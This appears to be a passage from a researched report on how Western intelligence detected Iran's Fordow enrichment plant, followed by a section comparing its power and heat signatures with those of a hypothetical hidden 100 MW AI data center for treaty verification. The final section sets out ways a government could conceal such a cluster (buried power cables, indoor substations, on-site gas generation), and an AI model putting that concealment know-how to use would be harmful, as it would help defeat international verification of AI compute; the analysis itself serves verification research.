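| 2008 | International Reporting Project | Anonymous current and former officials, October 2009 |
| Early 2009 | Albright and colleagues | Briefing for Albright on the day of the disclosure |
| "Earlier this year" (2009) | U.S. government | Official question-and-answer sheet |
| By spring 2009 | TIME | Panetta and other American officials |
| Summer 2009 | Deccan Herald | Reporting on when the three agencies corroborated their information |

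The dates differ partly because confidence grows gradually and the three governments also had to convince one another. The 2008 date is the outlier. If a series of breakthroughs had confirmed the plant's purpose by then, it is odd that Panetta's agency still had to spend much of 2009 finding out what was going on there. The officials may have been counting from the first good intercepts.

An official's statement at the White House briefing does not fit any of these dates. When a reporter asked what had finally convinced the agencies, the official replied that they had information about Iran's intent to build a covert centrifuge plant "from the very beginning" and had only been waiting for the construction to match that intent.

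Four allied services would probably not have disagreed about the site for years if the information had been good. The official may have meant an early report that some analysts believed and others didn't. The "beginning" is also unlikely to mean the first digging in 2002, because Albright and colleagues found no sign that Western intelligence knew before 2018 that the site originated in Iran's nuclear weapons program. The official was accusing Iran of planning a secret plant all along, and so had a reason to present the American evidence as old and firm. The more cautious wording of the question-and-answer sheet agrees better with the other accounts.

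The high-confidence assessment was that the plant was for enrichment, but it did not extend to whether Iran meant to use it for weapons. Officials told the Washington Post that they had largely inferred the plant's purpose from its design and from a size that made no sense for reactor fuel. They considered Iran's efforts to hide it the most significant evidence. In October they acknowledged that they had no "smoking-gun" evidence of a plan to make bomb material there. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fox News that this intention was unproven, although the signs were strong.

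### Why the governments waited

At the White House briefing, a reporter asked why the United States had waited years to expose the site, until Iran had nearly finished it. An official answered that exposing it earlier would have been "a terrible mistake", because a tunnel at an early stage could have had many uses. If the three governments had gone public in 2007, Iran could have shown inspectors an empty tunnel, called it a shelter and built the plant somewhere else. The agencies would have lost track of the plant, and their governments would have looked foolish.

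The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 based on intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist, so a weak case against Iran would have been especially damaging. President Barack Obama said he had held back the information on Fordow "to make sure the intelligence is right". One of his officials told the Washington Post that the previous administration's charges against Iran had been too vague and had raised doubts, particularly in Europe. Chinese officials were still skeptical in September 2009 and wanted to look at the evidence themselves. Deccan Herald reports that a British official compared the long surveillance of the site to the "stake-out of a building", in which the police know that something is wrong but have to wait for proof.

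By the summer of 2009 the evidence was good enough, and the reasons for waiting had become mainly diplomatic. Obama had told aides in April that he wanted the facts about the site raised early in any US talks with Iran. In late July he asked for a joint presentation with Britain and France, to be ready by the UN General Assembly in September. According to the New York Times, he wanted it in case Iran refused to negotiate, the information leaked or Iran declared the plant itself. In early September Iran agreed to hold talks on 1 October. A Western diplomat said critics would have blamed the three governments for "torpedoing the process" if they had accused Iran then.

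European governments wanted to expose the plant sooner, according to Jacquard. Waiting could reveal more about the plant's suppliers, and it was fairly safe while the halls had no centrifuges, since an unfinished plant makes no bomb material. But the agencies had to be sure they would notice when Iran was about to start enriching. By the time the plant was disclosed, American officials thought it might be only a few months from ready.

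### From the letter to the announcement

Iran wrote to the IAEA on 21 September 2009 that it had decided to build "a new pilot fuel enrichment plant" to enrich uranium to 5 percent, according to the agency's summary of the letter, which Arms Control Wonk's *Qom* (2009) reproduces. Iran cited its right to protect nuclear facilities by "passive defense", which includes burying them. It also said it had established the required infrastructure and would send more information "in an appropriate and due time". The letter contained so little detail that, according to the State Department cable, American officials only assumed it referred to the plant they had been watching.

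IAEA officials told two of Obama's advisers about the letter in New York on Tuesday evening. Five senior advisers discussed it in a hotel room into the early hours and met Obama on Wednesday morning. The White House decided to present its own evidence before Iran's description of the site as a small pilot plant could gain acceptance. That afternoon Obama told President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia about the site, and an Obama adviser told the Chinese.

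American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday afternoon, 24 September. The American talking points date the briefing to Wednesday, but the State Department cable and the White House transcript date it to Thursday. Fox News reported that IAEA officials in New York heard about the site on Wednesday and that the detailed briefing in Vienna followed a day later, which likely explains the discrepancy.

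On Thursday Obama also chaired a meeting of the UN Security Council, where European officials had urged him to make the accusation. The White House refused because it had not finished briefing its allies and the IAEA, and because it did not want to distract from a resolution on nuclear proliferation. During the meeting, his national security adviser, James Jones, took his Russian counterpart out of the chamber to tell him that the United States would go public.

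Obama, Prime Minister Gordon Brown and President Nicolas Sarkozy made the announcement in Pittsburgh on Friday morning, during a summit of the G20 group of large economies. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad replied in New York that what Iran had done was "completely legal". On Saturday Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the AEOI, said inspectors could visit the plant.

### The dispute over why Iran declared the plant

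American officials said that Iran wrote the letter because it had found out that its secret was no longer safe. The journalist and historian Gareth Porter challenged this explanation in a series of articles for the news agency Inter Press Service. He also questioned the American account of when Iran started building the plant.

In IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats*, Porter bases his argument about when Iran began the plant on the National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. In the published part, the agencies concluded that Iran had probably halted its covert enrichment work in 2003 and probably not restarted it by mid-2007. A source who knew the full text told Porter that it mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site. He concluded that work on the plant began well after March 2007, when Iran announced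 that it no longer had to report new plants early.

He had found a real inconsistency in the American position. On 25 September the White House said Iran had begun the plant before March 2007, but the question-and-answer sheet denied that the plant contradicted the 2007 estimate. As Crail notes, the estimate counted covert enrichment-related work as part of a weapons program. It is hard to see how such work could have remained halted until mid-2007 if Iran was already building a secret enrichment plant, unless construction did not count or the plant was purely civilian. Two former senior officials told the Washington Post in October that Fordow had undermined the estimate and that the agencies were reconsidering it.

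However, the estimate shows what American agencies knew in 2007, not what Iran was doing. If the agencies still did not know what the tunnels were for, they had no reason to describe them as an enrichment plant. The tunnels may have been among the more than a dozen suspect locations in the classified part of the estimate, but officials would not say.

Satellite images are better evidence for the date. Brannan put the start of construction between June 2006 and June 2007, a period mostly before Iran's announcement. That rules out a start in 2008, the date Porter had accepted from Salehi, unless the earlier work was for something else. By January 2010, Porter was citing Brannan's dates himself in Global Issues. The intelligence estimate does count against the White House claim about "the very beginning", because solid information about a secret enrichment plant should have reached the people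 who wrote the estimate.

Porter also doubted that the agencies had ever had firm proof. In Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up*, he inferred that the evidence was still ambiguous because they had not briefed the IAEA until three days after Iran's letter. A former official who had seen a summary of the evidence told him, "I think they didn't have the goods on them." But the delay also had diplomatic reasons, and the agencies gave the number of centrifuges before Iran did, so somebody had good information, whatever the summary contained.

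His doubts about Iran's motive are harder to dismiss. He argued that Iran had never meant to hide the plant from the IAEA and was waiting for a politically useful moment to declare it. At the White House briefing, an official first said the United States had "learned" that Iran knew the plant had been exposed, but later said only "we believe". The question-and-answer sheet gives "We do not know" as the answer to why Iran had revealed the plant.

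The change of wording may not mean much, since the official also confirmed that the United States had learned this before the letter arrived. The officials may have had evidence that Iran had discovered the leak but only inferred why it wrote to the IAEA. The talking points say only that Iranian fears of exposure "may have" prompted the timing.

The accounts also conflict on when American officials learned that Iran knew. The New York Times reported that it was late spring, and the Washington Post that it was about early September. At the briefing, an official would say only "fairly recently". If Iran had known since the spring, it waited months before writing, which weakens the link between the leak and the letter. If it found out around the beginning of September, it wrote within about three weeks. Ben-Yishai's report of an exposed British agent would explain how Iran found out, but he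 doesn't say when the agent was exposed.

Porter suggested two other motives, leverage in the coming talks and deterrence. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan called the plant "a winning card" for the negotiations and wrote that having many facilities was an effective defense, because an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. In January 2010 Porter went further and argued that Iran had wanted Western agencies to notice that it was burying nuclear sites. Iran may well have used the plant for bargaining and deterrence once it was public, but Kayhan's comments came after the disclosure, when Iran had good reason to present the exposure as an advantage.

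An earlier statement that Porter quotes fits his theory less well. In April 2007, days after Iran dropped the stricter reporting rule, Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician from the governing coalition, said that Iran "should not volunteer information" about its nuclear sites because the Americans might misuse it. This supports Porter's view that Iran dropped the rule because it feared an attack, but it also suggests that Iran wanted to keep new sites secret rather than advertise them.

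Iran may still have planned to declare the plant six months before uranium arrived, as the old rule required. But by its own schedule, it sent the letter about a year before that deadline, so something probably made it hurry. The talks could have been the reason, although a government that wanted credit for openness would have done better to name the site and invite the inspectors in the same letter. A vague letter makes more sense if Iran knew there had been a leak but not how much had been revealed. Porter himself thought that Iran left out the details to find out what the United States knew. The American explanation of the timing is therefore more likely, but only Iranian documents from before the leak could show whether Iran would have declared the plant if nobody had found it.

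## What inspectors and captured documents later showed

When the three governments exposed Fordow in September 2009, outsiders could not check most of their claims about the plant. Two later sources of evidence made this possible. IAEA inspectors entered the plant a month after the disclosure, and in 2018 Israel seized part of an Iranian archive that contained plans of the tunnels.

### The October 2009 inspection

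The inspectors went to Fordow on 26 and 27 October 2009 to compare the plant with a written description that Iran had sent on 18 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) reports that Iran let them into all areas. They photographed the piping and took dust samples to test for uranium.

Inspectors found most of the fittings of an enrichment plant but no centrifuges. Workers had laid the pads on which centrifuges stand and put up the header pipes that carry gas to and from them. They had also brought in cold traps to collect the gas, chemical traps to catch what the cold traps miss, and tanks for treating metal surfaces against corrosion. They had not yet connected any of this equipment.

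The inspectors confirmed the planned capacity of about 3,000 centrifuges and found that the design was consistent with "extensive information" that several governments had given the agency. The United States, Britain and France had briefed the agency more than three weeks before Iran sent its description, so they probably got the design from their own sources.

Their information is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how close the match was. It probably covered the layout and the number of machines better than the details of the piping. According to Albright and colleagues, American officials did not seem to have definitive evidence that Iran had designed the cascades for weapon-grade uranium.

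Iran told the inspectors it had brought no nuclear material to Fordow. Yet the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010) reports that samples from two of the tanks contained a few particles of depleted uranium. Iran said the tanks had come from Natanz, and the particles resembled ones found there. This explanation is credible because Iran had already said in October that some of the equipment came from Natanz.

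### The stripped hall

Almost ten years later, in 2019, the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute) published a more troubling account of the same visit. Albright and colleagues wrote that Iran showed the inspectors two halls. The piping in one suited low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were stripping out all the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the feed area, where ovens called autoclaves heat containers of solid uranium hexafluoride (UF6) to produce gas for the cascades.

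Iran told the inspectors that it was correcting mistakes. It had forgotten to paint the ceiling, and it needed bigger autoclaves.

Some of the inspectors suspected that Iran had built the stripped hall to make weapon-grade uranium and was hastily converting it. Their reasoning starts from the danger that too much uranium-235 in one place can set off an accidental chain reaction. Operators therefore keep highly enriched UF6 in small containers. Natural UF6 doesn't carry this risk in storage. The standard American cylinder for natural UF6 holds about 12.5 tonnes, while the kind approved for uranium of any enrichment holds about 25 kg. A hall that takes in uranium already enriched to 20 percent can therefore manage with small autoclaves and a small feed area.

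Such a hall also handles much less gas. Natanz took in 10,395 kg of natural UF6 in a little under a year, with between 4,000 and 5,000 centrifuges running. At that rate, half of Fordow's planned 3,000 centrifuges would take in three to four tonnes a year. An Iranian document that Israel later seized gives the output of the whole plant as 45 kg of weapon-grade UF6 a year. One kilogram of uranium at 90 percent contains as much uranium-235 as 4.5 kg at 20 percent, so the last stages of enrichment would need at least

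45 × 4.5 ≈ 200 kg

of feed a year, and somewhat more in practice, because some uranium-235 stays behind in the waste. A hall making reactor fuel would thus have to handle ten to twenty times as much gas as one making bomb material from 20 percent uranium.

According to Albright and colleagues, the feed and withdrawal areas and the instruments in the stripped hall suited the smaller flow. Some inspectors concluded that Iran had meant to enrich uranium from 3–5 percent to 20 percent in the intact hall, whose piping would also have allowed this. Iran would then have used the stripped hall to enrich it to 60 percent and finally to 90 percent.

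Iran's statement that it needed bigger autoclaves fits this theory and Iran's own account equally well, since converting the hall to natural uranium would have required them. It is harder to explain why the original feed area was too small. Iran had installed about 8,300 centrifuges at Natanz by then and should have known how large an autoclave has to be. But very few people in the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) knew about Fordow, and its designers may have made elementary mistakes because most of the country's experts were kept out of the project.

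The hall could also have been meant for a purpose between reactor fuel and bombs, enriching uranium from 3.5 to 20 percent. That would have required smaller feed equipment than starting with natural uranium, and Iran did later make 20 percent uranium at Fordow. Such a plan would still have contradicted the October 2009 declaration, which gave a limit of 5 percent. The inspectors reportedly thought the equipment was for feed enriched to more than 20 percent, which would rule out that plan, but nobody has published the measurements.

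Albright and colleagues don't say who told them about the stripped hall, and the IAEA's public reports don't mention it. They write that all the pipework was gone by a second visit two weeks later, but the IAEA's report of 16 November lists only the October visit, with the next planned for the end of November. The discrepancy may only be a misremembered date, but it suggests that the details came from memory rather than inspection records.

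The main contrary evidence is a drawing of the cascades that another government is said to have obtained. It reportedly dates from 2007 and shows that Iran was already planning cascades for low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues suggest that the AEOI may have prepared it as a cover story, or may have had two designs and chosen between them later. Both are possible, but a theory that can dismiss any innocent drawing as a cover story is hard to test. A better reply is that the inspectors themselves thought the intact hall had piping for low-enriched uranium, so the drawing contradicts them only if it covers both halls.

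After the first visit, Mohamed ElBaradei, still the head of the IAEA, publicly called the plant "nothing to be worried about". He accepted that Iran wanted a bunker in case Natanz was bombed.

Iran later changed the plant's declared purpose three times. In September 2010 it told the IAEA that only eight cascades would make low-enriched uranium and that the other hall would be for research on newer centrifuges. In June 2011 it said the eight cascades would instead make uranium enriched to 20 percent and that it had not decided what to do with the other hall. A fourth declaration added back uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. Declaring four purposes in less than three years suggests that Iran had not built the plant for any of them, although governments do change their plans and Iran had a reactor in Tehran that ran on 20 percent fuel.

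Albright and colleagues find the inspectors' conclusion the most convincing one, though they acknowledge that not everyone accepts it. It explains the small feed area better than Iran's story of two mistakes does. But it depends on unpublished observations, so it is a reasonable suspicion rather than an established fact.

### The nuclear archive

The evidence about Iran's original plans is stronger. In early 2018 Israeli agents removed about 55,000 pages of documents and another 55,000 computer files from a warehouse in Tehran. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Israeli officials thought this was about a fifth of the collection. The material mostly concerns the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons program of about 1999 to 2003, which aimed to make five bombs.

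Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed a tunnel plan from the archive on television on 30 April 2018. A day later, Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid the plan over a satellite image of Fordow and found that the tunnels in the plan reached the surface where the real portals were. Other drawings from the archive showed the long centrifuge hall and traps in the tunnels to stop blast and debris from bombs dropped at the entrances.

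The archive also contained a photograph of support buildings at a site that Iran called Al Ghadir, or project 4/402. Albright and colleagues compared the buildings and terrain with satellite images to identify the site as Fordow and date the photograph to 2004 or earlier.

According to a schedule from the first half of 2002, the Amad Plan was to start building its enrichment plant on 23 September 2001 and finish it on 18 March 2004. The plant should have been 10 percent complete by the time of the schedule, which lists actual progress as zero. This fits the IAEA's satellite images, in which construction first appears in 2002. The schedule calls the facility only "the plant", so the link to Fordow depends on the tunnel plans and the photograph.

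Two more documents concern the purpose of the plant. One is a draft agreement, which Israeli officials think dates from 2001, under which the AEOI would supply 3 percent enriched uranium and the Defense Ministry would take over enriching it to more than 90 percent. The other lists the plant's output as 45 kg of weapon-grade UF6 a year, which contains about 30 kg of uranium, enough for one or two bombs.

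The output figure is realistic. Three thousand centrifuges that performed as well as those at Natanz did in 2009 would make roughly 32 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from low-enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues estimate that the plant would have made less than 10 kg a year from natural uranium.

This difference helps resolve an objection from 2009, when *Figuring Out Fordow*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, argued that the plant was too small to be of much use for weapons unless Iran had several others like it. Iran had told the IAEA that it had no more undeclared plants, but days after the Federation published its first analysis, Iran announced that it would build ten new ones. The archive suggests a simpler explanation, that Fordow could be small because another plant would do the first part of the enrichment.

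The draft agreement does not specify which plant that would be. Natanz, which was still secret in 2001, was the obvious candidate. Once inspectors began to monitor Natanz, Fordow had no known secret source of low-enriched uranium.

Iran had also argued in 2009 that the size of its cascades proved the tunnels predated the enrichment plant. Crail, in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, cites a diplomat who said that each cascade at Fordow would have more centrifuges than the 164 used at Natanz. Dividing 3,000 centrifuges by 16 cascades gives nearly 190 per cascade. Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the available space, and that this showed the tunnel had not been designed for enrichment.

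If the archive is genuine, this argument fails, because planners in the Amad period were already working out how to fit centrifuges into the tunnel. One of their layouts shows 18 cascades, mostly in a space of 10 by 228 meters. Albright and colleagues estimate from the spacing that each cascade would have had about 168 machines, for a total of 3,024. Dividing that total among 16 cascades would put 189 machines in each, so Iran may have dropped two cascades and enlarged the others. It later settled on 16 cascades of 174 machines, or 2,784 in all.

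The two missing cascades were in a side tunnel, and Albright and colleagues think Iran might have meant them for the last step, from 60 to 90 percent. That is a guess based on an early design option, and the layout doesn't match the inspectors' theory very well, because it would have used a third of the cascades to enrich uranium above 20 percent, not half the plant. Iran could have changed the design between 2003 and 2009, but the layout is not independent proof of the inspectors' theory.

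The captured archive supports the claim that Iran designed Fordow to make bomb material. It doesn't show whether the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) kept that purpose when it took over the plant, because it has nothing on what happened there after Iran halted most of the Amad Plan in late 2003. The documents undermine Iran's account that the site began as a general-purpose shelter, but the AEOI may have received it in 2007, as Iran said.

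### How far outsiders can check the archive

Israel has given full copies of the archive material it took to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, but everyone else has seen only selections. In January 2019, Arnold and five colleagues from Harvard went to Israel, where intelligence officials showed them copies of some documents and a few originals. None of them could read Farsi or was an expert in authenticating documents. They also could not rule out that the rest of the archive contained evidence in Iran's favor.

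Albright relied on several briefings by Israeli officials. He and his co-authors published some of the documents, including the tunnel drawings and the draft agreement, so other analysts can examine those. But the output figure of 45 kg a year and the claim that all the tunnel drawings date from before about 2004 come from what the Israeli officials told them. Both claims therefore depend on the honesty and care of a government that strongly opposed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and wanted to discredit it.

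Iran says the archive is a fake. Its mission to the United Nations said it was "laughably absurd" to think Iran would leave sensitive files in "some random warehouse" in Tehran.

The match between the plans and the portals is a fairly weak test of this claim. The portals had been visible in public satellite images since 2009, so a forger could have drawn tunnels to match them. The layout of the halls is harder to fake, and the IAEA can check it because it has the documents and its inspectors have been inside. In 2019 the agency and the American government were still working to confirm that the archive was authentic.

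Arnold and colleagues nevertheless found the case for the archive's authenticity convincing, because the documents were so detailed and agreed so well with public information. A forgery on this scale would also have been risky for Israel, which handed the full set to inspectors who had spent years collecting their own evidence. The archive is probably genuine, but Israel selected the few pages about Fordow that it showed.

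### Scoring the intelligence

The table compares what American officials and their allies said about Fordow in 2009 with the later evidence.

| Item | The claim in 2009 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A tunnel complex on a Revolutionary Guards base near Qom | Inspectors visited the plant there | Correct |
| Type of plant | Centrifuge enrichment | Cascade piping, centrifuge pads and cold traps | Correct |
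| Size | About 3,000 centrifuges | 16 cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges | Correct |
| State of completion | Unfinished, with no enrichment before 2010 | No centrifuges by February 2010 and no enrichment until December 2011 | Correct, but the plant was further from operating than officials suggested |
| Start date | Construction before March 2007 and design work from 2006 | A planned start in 2001 and construction from about 2002 | Several years too late for the original project |
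| Original purpose | A secret plant that gave Iran the option of making weapon-grade uranium | A plant to make weapon-grade uranium for the Amad Plan | Partly correct, but without the link to the weapons program |

The type of plant was the hardest of the three fully correct items to determine, because images could not show it. The score covers only the claims officials made public, and they may have left out those they were less sure of.

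The White House said in September 2009 that the plant was probably "at least a few months, perhaps more" from being able to operate. *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, the US government's talking points, was more cautious and ruled out enrichment only before 2010. The plant started operating more than two years later, in December 2011, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nuclear security organization. The estimate may have been better than it looks, since exposure brought in inspectors and perhaps forced Iran to rebuild one of the halls, which could have delayed the plant. But Iran still had no centrifuges there in February 2010, and installing 3,000 of them would have taken some time in any case.

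The start date depends on which project one means. The governments that told the IAEA about design work in 2006 may have been right about the AEOI's version of the plant, which could have needed new drawings, but they seem not to have known that it was the second version. The statement that construction began before March 2007 was correct, as work had begun about five years before then. If officials had been able to prove this, it would have helped the American legal case considerably. Modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new plants, bound Iran only from February 2003, but it would still have covered much of the early work.

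The link to the Amad Plan was the most important thing the agencies missed. As far as Albright and colleagues can determine, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew about it before 2018. But Albright and Pabian wrote in 2018 that they had "long assessed" that the plant came out of the weapons program, and diplomats had said in 2009 that Iran started it as an enrichment plant in 2002. The archive added documentary evidence.

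According to Arnold and colleagues, Iran also dug a large tunnel complex at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, to cast and machine uranium parts for bombs. Israel and the United States both knew about the tunnel, but they did not recognize it as nuclear until Israel had the archive. Iran had bought the equipment but not yet installed it when work stopped in 2003, so there was little inside for an informant to describe. The archive also contains a video of centrifuges that the weapons program developed separately, and in 2019 outsiders still didn't know where that work had taken place.

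### How long detection took

The IAEA dates the first digging at Fordow to 2002. According to Albright and colleagues, one of the allied governments became more suspicious of a nuclear purpose in late 2007, and the allies reached high confidence in early 2009. Confidently identifying the site therefore took about six to seven years from the first digging, and establishing its link to the weapons program took about 16 years.

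Iran executed Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister, as a British spy. Three Western officials cited in The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023) said that he had provided intelligence on Fordow and that a British official passed it to Israel and other friendly agencies in 2008. Britain has never confirmed that he was its spy. If the report is right, the claim that the agencies understood the site by 2008 is more plausible than the 2009 accounts made it seem. The evidence about centrifuge equipment in early 2009 would then have confirmed what an informant had already told them.

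These intervals reflect Iran's pace as much as the agencies' skill. Albright and colleagues saw little progress between satellite images of June 2004 and March 2005, and the IAEA dates the restart of construction to 2006, so there was probably little new to notice for a time. The agencies became suspicious less than two years after construction restarted in 2006 or early 2007, and reached high confidence between two and three years after the restart.

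The agencies' record looks worse when judged against the schedule in the archive, which called for the plant to be finished in March 2004, more than three years before the allies became seriously suspicious. On that schedule, they would also have had less time to watch construction and fewer equipment deliveries to learn about. Iran could not keep to it because it had hardly any working centrifuges in 2003. The delays gave the agencies time to identify the plant almost three years before it enriched any uranium.

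## Power and heat in a centrifuge plant and in a data center

Fordow was discovered before it began running, so its electricity use and waste heat played no part. These two traces matter much more for a data center, where computers turn nearly all the power they draw into heat. A centrifuge plant and a data center use such different amounts of power that rough arithmetic is enough to compare them.

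### The load of 3,000 centrifuges

Power figures for the 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges planned for Fordow are hard to find, but Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, gives one for the P-2, a faster Pakistani model. It draws 200 watts, and at that rate Fordow's machines would need

3,000 × 200 W = 600 kW.

The load can also be worked out from the amount of enrichment. A P-2 does about five separative work units a year and uses 1,752 kilowatt-hours in that time, or about 350 per unit. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* puts the output of an IR-1 at about 0.8 units a year. If the IR-1 used as much energy per unit as the P-2, the whole set would need

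3,000 × 0.8 × 350 ≈ 840,000 kWh a year,

which is an average load of only 96 kW. This is probably too low, because a poor centrifuge loses power to friction however little uranium it separates. The first figure is probably too high, since the IR-1 spins more slowly than the P-2. The comparisons below use 600 kW, which if anything makes the centrifuges look easier to detect than they were.

The rest of the site needs power too, for lights, fans, chillers and the ovens that heat the uranium feed. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) estimates that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter. Analysts derived a figure of 1.4 square meters per centrifuge from Natanz, so 3,000 centrifuges would take up 4,200 square meters, and a plant that size would use about 670 kW. Ventilating and cooling a tunnel complex might add to that,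 but 2 MW would be a generous allowance for everything at Fordow.

### Why centrifuge plants are hard to detect

Wood and colleagues compare a centrifuge plant's power use to that of an average food-service business, and conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect the plant. Midday sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square meter, so even if the plant were above ground, its heat would add little to what the ground absorbs on a clear day.

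Older enrichment plants were far easier to find. They used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers with hundreds or thousands of large compressors, and needed about 10,000 watts per square meter. R. Scott Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), wrote that the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit by 1945. He wrote that a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator.

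*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that controls on technology no longer stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that the properties of these centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect.

Other emissions are little help in finding a centrifuge plant. Very little uranium gas leaks out, and Wood and colleagues estimate that it can be detected only within a few kilometers. The centrifuges' motors run on alternating current at an unusual frequency, which produces a distinctive magnetic field. Habib calculated that a sensor could detect the field from 1,000 unshielded P-2 machines at 0.5 to 3 km. An aluminum casing 10 mm thick would reduce the range to a few hundred meters. The field weakens with the cube of distance, so a much bigger plant is only slightly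 easier to detect. At Fordow, the rock would have weakened the field further.

All of these methods require knowing roughly where the plant is. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released* (Kemp, 2008) therefore proposes looking instead for the conversion plant that makes the uranium hexafluoride. Gas that escapes from such a plant reacts with moisture in the air to form particles that might be detectable over a wide area. This method would not have exposed Fordow if Iran had meant to supply it from the declared conversion plant at Isfahan.

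### A 100-megawatt cluster in Fordow's main hall

Fordow's main hall, at 250 m by 13 m, has a floor of 3,250 square meters. Suppose that a government wants to put AI computers drawing 100 MW in a hall of that size. The computers sit in racks, which are tall cabinets, and a rack of the Nvidia hardware that was current in 2025 draws about 130 kW. The cluster would need

100,000 kW / 130 kW ≈ 770 racks.

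At 3 square meters each, including a share of the aisles, the racks would take up 2,310 square meters, or 71 percent of the hall. Racks of the 2026 generation draw roughly 200 kW each, so only 500 would be needed, and they would cover 1,500 square meters, less than half of the hall.

The cluster also needs transformers, switchgear, batteries, pumps and heat exchangers, which can easily take up as much room as the racks. With 2026 hardware, 1,750 square meters would be left for this equipment, which might be just enough if the largest items went elsewhere.

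Existing data centers use much more space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that a 10 MW facility fits in about 2,000 square meters. At that density, 100 MW would take 20,000 square meters, or six Fordow halls. A 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But builders on open land have little reason to save space, and the 10 MW estimate assumes older chips. A government paying to excavate rock would pack the racks tightly. The excavation could therefore be about as large as Fordow's main hall, or several times larger with a more conventional layout.

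A 100 MW cluster draws about 170 times as much power as Fordow's centrifuges and at least 50 times as much as the whole site. Spread over the hall, its load would be about 31,000 watts per square meter, three times that of a gaseous diffusion plant. In its power use, a data center would therefore be more like the gaseous diffusion plants, which were easy to find, than the centrifuge plants that replaced them.

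A data center that used as little power as Fordow could be just as inconspicuous. The usual yardstick for AI hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW, including servers and networking, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A data center using 600 kW could therefore run only about 400 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even a facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or hotel. But 600 kW is enough to enrich uranium for about one bomb a year, whereas 400 H100s are far too few to train a leading AI model.

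### Getting the power in

The current in a three-phase power line is

*I* = *P* / (√3 × *V* × *f*),

where *P* is the power, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the power factor, which is typically about 0.95. On a 20,000-volt distribution line, 600 kW is a current of 18 amperes, which an ordinary line on poles can carry. To supply 100 MW at the same voltage would take about 3,000 amperes, several times the capacity of such a line. At 132,000 volts the current falls to 460 amperes, but now the site needs a high-voltage line, usually on steel towers, and a substation to bring the voltage down again.

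*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that public satellite images show the transmission lines of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centers. It adds that probably no large data center currently gets its power through buried lines. That is a reasonable description of commercial practice, but it is weak evidence of what a government hiding a data center would do. Cities routinely bury high-voltage cables, and Teague and colleagues note that seabed cables carry gigawatts. The trench for a cable would be visible while it was open, but might be hard to notice a few years later.

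The substation is harder to hide because it usually stands outdoors on a gravel or concrete lot full of transformers and metal frames. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside a building. Iran put Fordow's transformers in a utilities building, and it could have put larger ones in a building or underground.

The grid operator would also see the load. A data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten list electricity records among the ways to find one. Foreign analysts would need the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding its own data center would presumably not allow.

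The alternative is to generate the power on site. With gas-fired generators the fuel flow is

*Q* = *P* / (*η* × *H*),

where *η* is the efficiency and *H* is the energy in a cubic meter of gas, about 10 kWh. At 40 percent efficiency this gives

100,000 kW / (0.4 × 10 kWh per cubic meter) = 25,000 cubic meters an hour.

At a pressure of 60 atmospheres and a speed of 10 m per second, that much gas would fit through a pipe 12 cm wide. A buried gas pipe could be much less conspicuous than a power line, especially in a country with as large a gas network as Iran's. Diesel would be harder to hide, because the generators would burn about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 truckloads. The centrifuges at Fordow could have run on one truckload every eight days.

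Generating power on site from gas makes the power supply easier to hide but the site's heat harder to hide. To supply 100 MW of electricity at 40 percent efficiency, the generators also release 150 MW of heat. The computers turn the electricity into heat too, so the site has to get rid of 250 MW in all. Much of the generators' heat leaves in exhaust at several hundred degrees. The turbines are also easy to recognize if they stand in the open. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 of them at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, although xAI had sought permits for only 15.

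### Getting the heat out

The heat from the computers has to go into air, water or rock. For air, the necessary flow is

*Q* = *P* / (*ρ* × *c* × Δ*T*),

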